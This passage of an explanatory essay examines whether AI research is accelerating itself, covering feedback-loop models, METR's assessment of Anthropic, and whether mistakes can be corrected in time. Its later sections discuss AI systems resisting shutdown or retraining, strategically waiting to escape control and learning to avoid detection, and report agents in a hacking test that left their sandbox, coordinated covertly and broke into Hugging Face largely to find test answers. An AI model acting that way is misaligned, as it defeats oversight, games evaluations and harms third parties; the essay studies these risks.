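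Software efficiency must have a ceiling too. Davidson and Houlden represent it by reducing *r* a little each time efficiency doubles, until *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose *r* starts at 2 and the ceiling is 20 doublings away, at about a million times the starting efficiency. Then *r* falls by 0.1 with each doubling and reaches 1 after 10 doublings. Progress would slow down after that, but the software would already be about a thousand times as efficient as at the start. So a ceiling rules out infinite growth, but software may still improve by a dangerous amount before reaching it.

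*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, similarly argues that growth of this kind in nature usually bends into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite. It adds that nobody knows where the curve would bend for AI research.

### Weak links

The remaining obstacle is work that AI can't do. Suppose people spend nine weeks of a ten-week research project writing code and analysing results, and one week deciding what to try next. If AI did the nine weeks' work instantly, the project would take one week, so research would be ten times as fast. It couldn't get any faster while people still needed a week to decide. To make the project 100 times as fast, AI would have to take over 99 percent of the work.

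In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls such tasks weak links and argues that AI must take over the vast majority of them before the economy can grow much faster. His main example is computers. A desktop computer gives people 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide what to calculate. If software makes up 2 percent of the economy and every other task stays the same, even unlimited software would make people only about 2 percent richer.

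Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, test the idea on American data. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines. The gain builds gradually as machines take over more tasks. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their paper suggests that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

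These results depend heavily on how quickly AI takes over the weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30 percent. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They argue that bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

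Jones and Tonetti have the better case for the economy as a whole, where many weak links are tasks that are physical or involve other people. Their evidence is less relevant to AI research, which involves far fewer such tasks. AI research still has some weak links, such as choosing which experiments are worth the computing power, and nobody knows how soon AI will make those choices as well as the best researchers.

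Jones also warns that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner and the benefits later. An AI that is superb at software but mediocre at everything else couldn't run an economy, yet someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues offer a general rule that covers all these obstacles. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements to the software. To get the strength of this loop, we multiply the elasticities of its steps. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. If there are several loops, we add their strengths. AI progress can accelerate without any extra people or chips if the total is greater than 1.

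The threshold is 1 because once software is 1 percent more efficient, improvements must be 1 percent larger for efficiency to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

Suppose a 1 percent rise in efficiency makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and a 1 percent rise in capability lets the company find improvements 0.5 percent faster. This loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Efficient software may also help directly, because researchers can build on what they already know. If this second loop has a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.9, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. But if better models can do more of the research, a 1 percent rise in capability might let the company find improvements 0.8 percent faster instead of 0.5. The total would then be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.14, and progress would accelerate.

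The strengths of the steps in a feedback loop multiply, so one step near zero makes the whole loop weak, even if the others are strong. This also explains why the steam engine caused no explosion of invention. Engines helped people mine much more coal, but having more coal did almost nothing to produce new designs.

The simple model with *r* is a special case of this rule that assumes 1 percent more efficiency produces 1 percent more research effort. If it produced only half a percent more, *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. So an estimate of *r* above 1 doesn't by itself show that an explosion will follow. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that today's loops are still too weak to cause one, though they seem to be getting stronger.

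The total can also fall again. Suppose an AI system needs two programs that each use half of its computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that program no longer needed any computing power, the system would only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", which end when the part that AI can't improve uses most of the computing power.

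Other loops involve money. Better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips, and a single company can benefit from this long before the economy grows faster. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models finds that machines able to produce more machines would be enough to raise growth greatly, while automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The money loop also gives outsiders more influence. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

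Burtsev compares the process to an epidemic, which grows if its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, is above 1. Suppose one more unit of capability could make research 10 percent more productive, but only 60 percent of that benefit survives testing, review and training, for a real gain of 6 percent. If the same unit also makes further research 5 percent harder, the reproduction number is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, and improvements multiply. If stricter review let only 40 percent of the benefit through, the number would fall to 0.8, and improvements would die out.

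Companies can also cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published papers and departing employees. Their combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. So a company's promise to keep its own loop below the threshold wouldn't be enough to prevent runaway progress.

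### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI might get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities that help improve AI software "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". AI could speed up its own development with only the narrow ones. A model that kept finding cheaper ways to train its successors might learn little about managing a hospital, perhaps because its developer had too little data about hospitals.

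They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one, probably in mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can quickly check the answer. This makes the normal-technology view easier to reconcile with fast progress in the laboratory, since banks and hospitals would still adopt AI slowly. But it is less reassuring about safety, because an AI can also quickly check whether it has broken into a computer.

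Faster progress in one area might also spread to others. While trying to raise its score on a benchmark, an AI system could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples. A later system that used this method might learn hospital management in weeks.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson came to expect another great acceleration in economic growth by studying history, without relying on a theory of how AI improves itself. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* and later essays, he divides the past into periods of roughly steady growth. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years once industry had spread.

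Growth therefore became about 280 times as fast in the first transition and 60 times as fast in the second. If a third transition were similar, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. That sounds as absurd now as a doubling time of 15 years would have sounded to an economist in 1700 who knew only the history of farming.

Two transitions are very little evidence, and the earliest figures rest on guesses about population size. We can't tell from Hanson's record when another jump will come or whether AI will cause it. Growth in the United States has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, but the earlier jumps in Hanson's record weaken the argument that it will therefore continue at that rate.

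The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the long acceleration that closely resembles the model with *r*. For most of history, better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas improved farming. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, so higher incomes no longer automatically led to more researchers. AI could restore the loop, since a company could spend its income on chips to run AI that does research.

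In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people have improved their tools, schools and science but have never redesigned the brain that does the inventing. AI could rewrite the program that does the inventing, so he thought growth rates from a world of unchanged brains were a poor guide to what would happen next. He also thought a single project might overtake the rest of the world. According to Davidson and Houlden, he argued in 2013 that an intelligence explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds", and drew on evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth.

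Hanson distrusted an argument built on concepts that nobody had tested on past cases. He also thought progress comes from many small innovations in many places. Companies buy, copy and build on one another's work, so he expected the whole economy to speed up together instead of one project getting far ahead of the rest.

Events so far give both views some support. Several companies have stayed within months of one another, and they needed enormous numbers of chips and thousands of employees, which fits Hanson's view better. But they have made progress mainly with general learning methods, rather than the large collection of specialised tools we would expect from Hanson's account. The main dispute remains unsettled because people still direct the research, so nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does all of it.

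### Which arguments depend on *r*

Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute about whether one project would get far ahead of the others depends partly on *r*. Suppose two companies follow the same path in the simple model, but one starts six months later. When it starts, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as its own. Two and a half years later, that ratio is 1.2 if *r* is 0.7, still 1.4 if *r* is 1, and 4.9 if *r* is 2. The familiar argument that competitors catch up with a monopolist therefore holds if *r* is below 1 but not if it is above 1, unless the rivals can copy the leader's work.

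The argument that lawmakers can respond once they see a problem also depends on *r*. The European Union took about three years to turn the first draft of its AI Act into law. In the first three years of the simple model, software becomes about 5 times as efficient if *r* is 0.7, 8 times if *r* is 1 and 68 times if *r* is 2. Fast improvement also weakens the case for learning from use, because by the time doctors had learned to spot one model's mistakes, they might already be using a very different model.

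With a low *r*, these arguments would apply again only if the initial jump in speed were also modest. They would still apply with a high *r* if regulators or companies deliberately left enough time between models.

Many other arguments don't depend on *r*. Large companies can use regulation to keep out small ones whether AI improves quickly or slowly. Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing, is a point of logic. If thousands of hospitals used copies of one model with a hidden flaw, their patients would be in danger even if nobody built a better model.

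## What measurements of AI-driven AI research show

Many arguments depend on the returns to research, but outsiders can't measure these returns directly, because only the AI companies know how fast their software improves and how much work goes into it. Most public evidence is indirect, such as test scores, lines of code, and researchers' impressions of how much AI helps them.

The most thorough outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

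### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

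METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI, designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, which is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

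METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it couldn't publish. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in a document published with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. The newer models make a lasting change in pace more likely. From the released models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace.

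### Why the figure could be 1.1 or 2.9

An index of ability has no natural unit like the metre. If a new model solves 50 tasks that its predecessor couldn't, the number of points it gains depends on how difficult those tasks are, which researchers have to estimate. Brinsa reports that METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and got results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The 95 percent interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score.

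The figure also depends on the choice of companies, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons METR gives for the gap: Anthropic's earlier results may have understated how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Anthropic may also have started slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its scores rose by 10 points a year while its rivals' rose by 15, and that its pace then increased to 20. Its pace would have doubled but would be only a third faster than its rivals'. Part of the doubling would be Anthropic catching up, which any company can do by copying its competitors.

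The tasks in the index are also easy to check, and AI improves fastest at such tasks, so the index may exaggerate overall progress. It could also understate it. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's warning that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

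METR guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the present acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI accounts for an increase of 0.8 times the old pace and everything else for 0.2, so without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. If Anthropic is actually moving at only 1.3 times its old pace, AI accounts for an increase of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 times the old pace.

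METR is confident that the acceleration did not happen because Anthropic increased its training computing power faster than before. It thinks some other causes played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that colleagues now use AI to try many ideas they would once have skipped, because each used to take a day or two to program. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, so the 80 percent figure is an informed guess rather than a measurement.

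Anthropic mostly uses AI as an assistant. METR reported that AI there can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". So recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, with no people involved, has not begun at Anthropic.

METR also looked for obstacles that might soon stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of chips, data or new ideas, and found no sign of a serious one in the next twelve months. But its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. This conclusion matters more than any other finding for predicting what happens next, but thezvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it from the public version.

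### What Anthropic removed, and what it had said in August

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the key evidence before publication. According to Bot Mutiny, the cuts included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, which anyone would need to calculate *r*. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

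Readers therefore have to trust METR, which has disclosed some reasons for caution. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises their redactions. Its record is fairly reassuring, though, since METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

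The investigation also shows how much a company's public statements can leave out. According to Benzinga (2026), the risk report Anthropic published in August said that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa describes the private version, which METR read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and wrote that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

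Anthropic and METR were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's report compared the company's research with the same research done without AI, while METR's headline figure compared the company's speed with its past speed. If METR's guess of 80 percent is right, the additional help from AI multiplies Anthropic's speed by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. AI's total effect would be somewhat larger, since researchers were already getting some help from it before October 2025.

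The exact figure matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning sign. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" by the time of the November report.

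Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to its safety policy. Others were more surprised. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Thezvi also supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

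### The public index has hardly sped up

Scores for the best publicly available models don't show a doubling. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the highest ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. That is a little faster than the average, but a single strong model could easily account for the difference.

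Anthropic could have doubled its own pace without much effect on this trend, because the trend follows the highest score from any company, and that score rises no faster when a company that was behind catches up. The trend also leaves out unreleased models, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that the acceleration is visible only when they are included. If he is right, the acceleration should appear in the public index within months, as Anthropic and its rivals release those models. If the public index stays at 14 to 16 points a year through 2027, METR's 1.9 will look more like the result of Anthropic catching up, or of a quirk in its own index.

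An acceleration in the index also isn't enough to show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the highest score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. That change was almost as large as the one METR found, and it began when AI still did very little AI research.

Individual jumps have several possible explanations too. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined the unusually high score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. It suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the model to its internal tests, or might have used more computing power than the usual trend would predict, in which case later models could fall back to a slower pace. METR's finding about training computing power makes the computing power explanation less likely for the period since October 2025 as a whole, but doesn't address whether the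 model was tuned to the tests.

### Estimates that the loop is still too weak

The best public estimate of how strong the feedback loop is comes from Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and one coauthor work at METR. The group calculates that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using the productivity gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since companies introduced coding agents.

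The difference grows quickly over several points. A model that scores five points higher than its predecessor would raise research productivity by a factor of

1.09⁵ ≈ 1.5 at the estimated rate, and 1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0 at the threshold.

So each such model would have to make researchers twice as productive as the last one did, but current models seem to make them only about one and a half times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Engineers may overstate how much AI helps them, which would put the true figure below 9 percent, but Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that it has been rising lately.

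Two other critics, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, reach a similar conclusion from the cost of research. In a piece published by Noahpinion, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has become more expensive. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs are compatible with METR's result, because a company can still make faster progress if its budget grows faster than the price. But they imply that the acceleration would fade if investors stopped paying for it.

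In September, the writer Ramez Naam gave four reasons on the same site to doubt that an intelligence explosion is near. OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short parts of the research process. Returns to research diminish, so each improvement in AI should speed up research less than the one before. For the same reason, further acceleration would take exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

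METR's report weakens the last of these, although it relies on models that Naam couldn't have known about. His point about short tasks still has support. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

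The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects these limits to disappear soon. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models improved very quickly because they could practise on problems with answers that a computer can check. He adds that an AI researcher would work about ten times as fast as a person and never stop. Working 168 hours a week instead of about 40, it would do 10 × 168 ÷ 40 = 42 times as much work, close to Patel's figure of 50. But this is an estimate of how much work each AI researcher would do. It doesn't measure how many improvements remain to be found or how many chips it would take to test them, which is what worries Naam, Garicano and Imas.

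### How progress can double below the threshold

METR's doubling and Cunningham's estimate can both be true, because a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still amplify growth from other sources.

Suppose that hiring people and buying chips would by themselves raise software efficiency by 20 percent a year. If the loop has a strength of 0.2, that 20 percent leads to another 0.2 × 20 = 4 percent, which leads to a further 0.8 percent, and so on. Growth eventually settles at

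20 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 25 percent a year.

If better models raise the strength of the loop to 0.6, growth settles at

20 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 50 percent a year.

Progress has doubled, although the company adds people and chips no faster than before and the loop is still well below the threshold of 1. METR's finding that growth in training computing power did not speed up is therefore less decisive than it sounds. That power was still growing, and a weak loop can turn steady growth in chips into faster growth in capability.

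The two kinds of loop would behave very differently if the company stopped adding people and chips. Let *s* be the strength of the loop and *g* the growth rate when the additions stop. In this model, the growth rate after *t* years is

*g* ÷ (1 + (1 − *s*) × *g* × *t*).

The table starts every case at 50 percent a year.

| Strength of the loop | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
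|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 42% | 36% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 56% | 63% | 100% |

With a strength of 0.6, the speed falls by half after five years, while with 1.2 it doubles with nothing added. Before the additions stop, an outsider who saw only test scores might be unable to tell the companies in the first and last rows apart.

A weak loop is also only partly reassuring. Companies are still adding people and chips, so for now progress can be just as fast as with a strong loop, and regulators would have just as little time. The difference is that governments or investors could slow a weak loop by limiting what goes into it.

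### Lines of code and workers' impressions

AI companies often cite simpler measures, which are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems. It also notes that nobody has audited these figures, and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

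Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold increase in code implies AI has more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his note. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs a fixed amount of code and other work, then even AI that wrote all the code instantly would at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold increase would mean either that coding used to take seven-eighths of their time or that each project now uses much more code.

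Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful. One reader of Kwa's note replied that his team now tests more product ideas in code but finds about as many good ones as before. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic admitted that in late 2025 Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code.

Workers' impressions vary even more. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was four times. Anthropic thought the true figure was a little lower, citing METR's finding that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain is very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic could do equally well without AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast, in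 meetings as well as at the keyboard.

By October, employees were claiming to be about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR gave this very little weight, because the figure came from informal polls in which people clicked an emoji. Even if the answers were accurate, the company need not be improving its models 12 times as fast. If AI did 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45 percent took as long as before, the whole process would take

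0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

of the old time, and so would be twice as fast. The slow part could include waiting for a training run to finish or deciding which experiment to try next. A 12-fold gain at the desk is therefore consistent with METR's estimate for the company, though it adds little support for it.

Test results avoid the problem of self-assessment but have their own limits. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large improvement on a task that is part of AI research, but the task suits AI especially well because a computer can measure the result at once. Engineers have also probably already tuned the code that Anthropic uses for its largest models, so that code may have less room for improvement.

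The most relevant measure is the share of research that AI directs. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The analyst Benjamin Todd extrapolated from this trend that Claude could lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26 percent, although companies usually automate the easiest work first. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so the trend may partly reflect how the models rate their own work.

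### Observations that would settle the question

The clearest test would be to observe AI progress when computing power and staff stop growing. Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips to run this test, but a shortage might force them to. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power supply, capital or the wider economy may eventually limit the growth of computing power. If AI progress kept accelerating during such a shortage, the loop would be above the threshold. A single year might not be enough to tell. In the table, growth after one year is 42 percent with a weak loop and 56 percent with a strong one, and METR's interval for a whole year's acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

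Companies could get an answer sooner by measuring the loop with each new generation of models. They could randomly assign research projects to teams using either the old model or the new one, then count the useful improvements each team found with the same computing power. If a model that scored five ECI points higher repeatedly produced twice as many improvements, the loop would be close to Cunningham's threshold. If it produced one and a half times as many, the loop would be about as strong as Cunningham and his colleagues now estimate. They also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, chips and data, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic removed some of this information from METR's report, but it could give the figures to inspectors in confidence.

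Researchers should also test whether AI improves as quickly at work that doesn't resemble the benchmarks. They could give successive models open-ended problems that no developer has trained them on, and have experts judge the results without knowing which model produced them. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete is of limited use for this, because its estimates become unreliable beyond about 16 hours. If models began improving twice as fast on benchmarks but no faster than before on open-ended work, the feedback loop in AI research might still be operating, but the acceleration would probably be limited to work that resembles the benchmarks.

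## Whether mistakes with AI can be corrected in time

If AI companies improve their models twice as fast as before, everyone else has half as long to find out what is wrong with each one. That matters because most general arguments for innovation assume trial and error, in which people try something new, see what goes wrong and fix it. Trial and error works under four conditions:

1. People notice the error.
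2. The damage stays small enough to recover from.
3. Somebody can still act.
4. People learn the lesson before they make the next, larger error.

Whether people can correct mistakes with AI in time depends partly on how long a correction takes compared with how often new systems arrive. Suppose a group of hospitals takes two months to notice that an AI system misreads a certain kind of scan, four months to find the cause, and six months to agree on a remedy and install it. They would finish before the next version if a more powerful one arrived every 18 months, but if one arrived every six months, they would have changed systems twice by then. AI might help them find the cause faster, but it won't do much to speed up a court case or a five-year study of patients.

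### Aircraft, petrol and refrigerators

Aviation meets these conditions well, though people still make mistakes while they are learning. After the Comet crash of January 1954, the airline stopped flying the type, and engineers made dozens of changes to guard against every cause they could think of. They had not yet found the real cause, metal fatigue. Flights resumed on 23 March, and another Comet broke up 16 days later. The second error was no larger than the first, since each destroyed one aircraft. Investigators therefore still had time to find the fatigue, and they did so within the year.

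Leaded petrol shows how a mistake can continue when people can't see the damage. In 1921 the American engineer Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Three years later, lead poisoning killed five workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the compound. Manufacturers suspended sales while a government committee examined drivers and garage workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer use might reveal a slower kind of poisoning. Sales resumed, and for about forty years most of the research came from a laboratory that the industry paid for.

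By the time independent scientists raised the alarm in the 1960s, carmakers had designed engines around the additive. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Doctors had noticed the dying workers at once, but slight damage to every child's brain was much harder to notice, partly because there were hardly any unexposed children for comparison.

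Midgley also helped to develop CFCs, the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The damage happened decades later and high in the atmosphere, so nobody could have discovered it by observing the refrigerators themselves. Chemists warned of it in 1974 based on calculations, eleven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. CFCs stay in the air so long that scientists don't expect the hole to close until around the 2060s.

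People were also lucky. The chemist Paul Crutzen later pointed out that the industry could have based its products on bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, and he thought it would have caused an ozone hole over the whole world, in every season, during the 1970s, when scientists barely understood the chemistry. Trial and error alone would have been too slow, so it mattered a great deal that a few chemists had predicted the harm before anyone measured it.

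### Collingridge's dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when people don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town planning its first roads could easily leave space for trams, but its planners don't know how bad traffic will get. Fifty years later the town has traffic jams, and adding tram lines would mean demolishing houses.

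Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to prefer technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to correct.

Fast progress makes the early ignorance last longer, because each new model may behave in ways that the previous one didn't. It's less clear how fast progress affects the difficulty of correcting mistakes later. People were stuck with leaded petrol for fifty years, but a company that changes its model every six months isn't stuck with any particular model. It may still come to depend on AI in general. An insurer that has dismissed its claims staff can switch to a rival's model in a day, but would need years to rebuild the department. Switching also won't help if all the models share the same fault.

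If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to adapt, most of them will not become so dependent soon, and society will have more time to correct mistakes in how people use AI. But slow adoption does not give more time to correct mistakes inside the AI companies.

### What changes during three years of rule-making

Suppose lawmakers spend three years writing a rule about AI. One way to measure what happens meanwhile is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Researchers have estimated that it doubles every seven months or, more recently, every four. Over 36 months it would grow by a factor of

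2^(36 ÷ 7) ≈ 35 or 2^(36 ÷ 4) = 512.

If AI could do one-hour tasks when the lawmakers started, it would be able to do tasks that take about a working week by the time they finished, or about three months at the faster rate.

These numbers measure capability, and harm need not grow with it. A system that can work for a week instead of an hour isn't 35 times as dangerous, and if it spends the week preparing tax returns, it may be no more dangerous. The growth factor also depends on the measure used. At its recent pace, the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by only about 45 points in the same three years. Some rules would also stay useful longer than others. A duty to test models and report accidents would still make sense after three years, although a rule that lists dangerous models by name would be useless by then.

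The European Union's AI Act took longer than three years to have much effect.

| Date | Step | Time since the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission publishes a draft | – |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act | 3 years 2 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules on general models | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants | 6 years 7 months |
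| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 7 years 3 months |

The last two dates come from an amendment of July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so the amendment delayed them by 16 months. In that time, the time horizon would grow about 5-fold at the slower rate and 16-fold at the faster one. The delay matters less than that growth suggests for a program that ranks job applicants, because old and new programs can treat people unfairly in much the same way. The speed of AI progress caused more trouble with general models. The Act's first draft had no separate rules for them, and lawmakers had to add some during the negotiations, during which ChatGPT appeared.

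### When the first failure may be the last

People can usually repair a machine because it doesn't resist. An AI system that pursues a goal might resist being switched off or retrained. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others conclude that people may get only one attempt. While systems are too weak to resist, developers can survive failures and adjust their methods. Once a system is strong enough to resist successfully, nobody can correct it after a failure or improve the methods for another attempt. The developers' methods would therefore have to work the first time on a kind of system they had never handled.

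Many people reply that weaker systems will fail first, and that developers will learn from those failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four generations of AI each try once to escape human control, and that their chances of success are 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The chance that the first three attempts all fail is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75.

People would then probably have three warnings before they faced a really dangerous system. But suppose each system can judge its own chances and acts only if they are at least even. The first three generations would behave perfectly, the fourth would succeed half the time, and nobody would have had a warning.

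The reply therefore depends on systems acting before they are likely to win. They might do so because they misjudge their chances, or because they have no reason to wait, for example if their developers are about to replace them with a model that has different goals. However, developers could lose these warnings by retraining a system every time they catch it misbehaving. The system might learn to behave well, or it might only learn to avoid detection.

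### Nine days in July

The incidents of 2026 partly test both arguments. In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, in a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online, shared their discoveries through an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, largely to look for answers to the test. They ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

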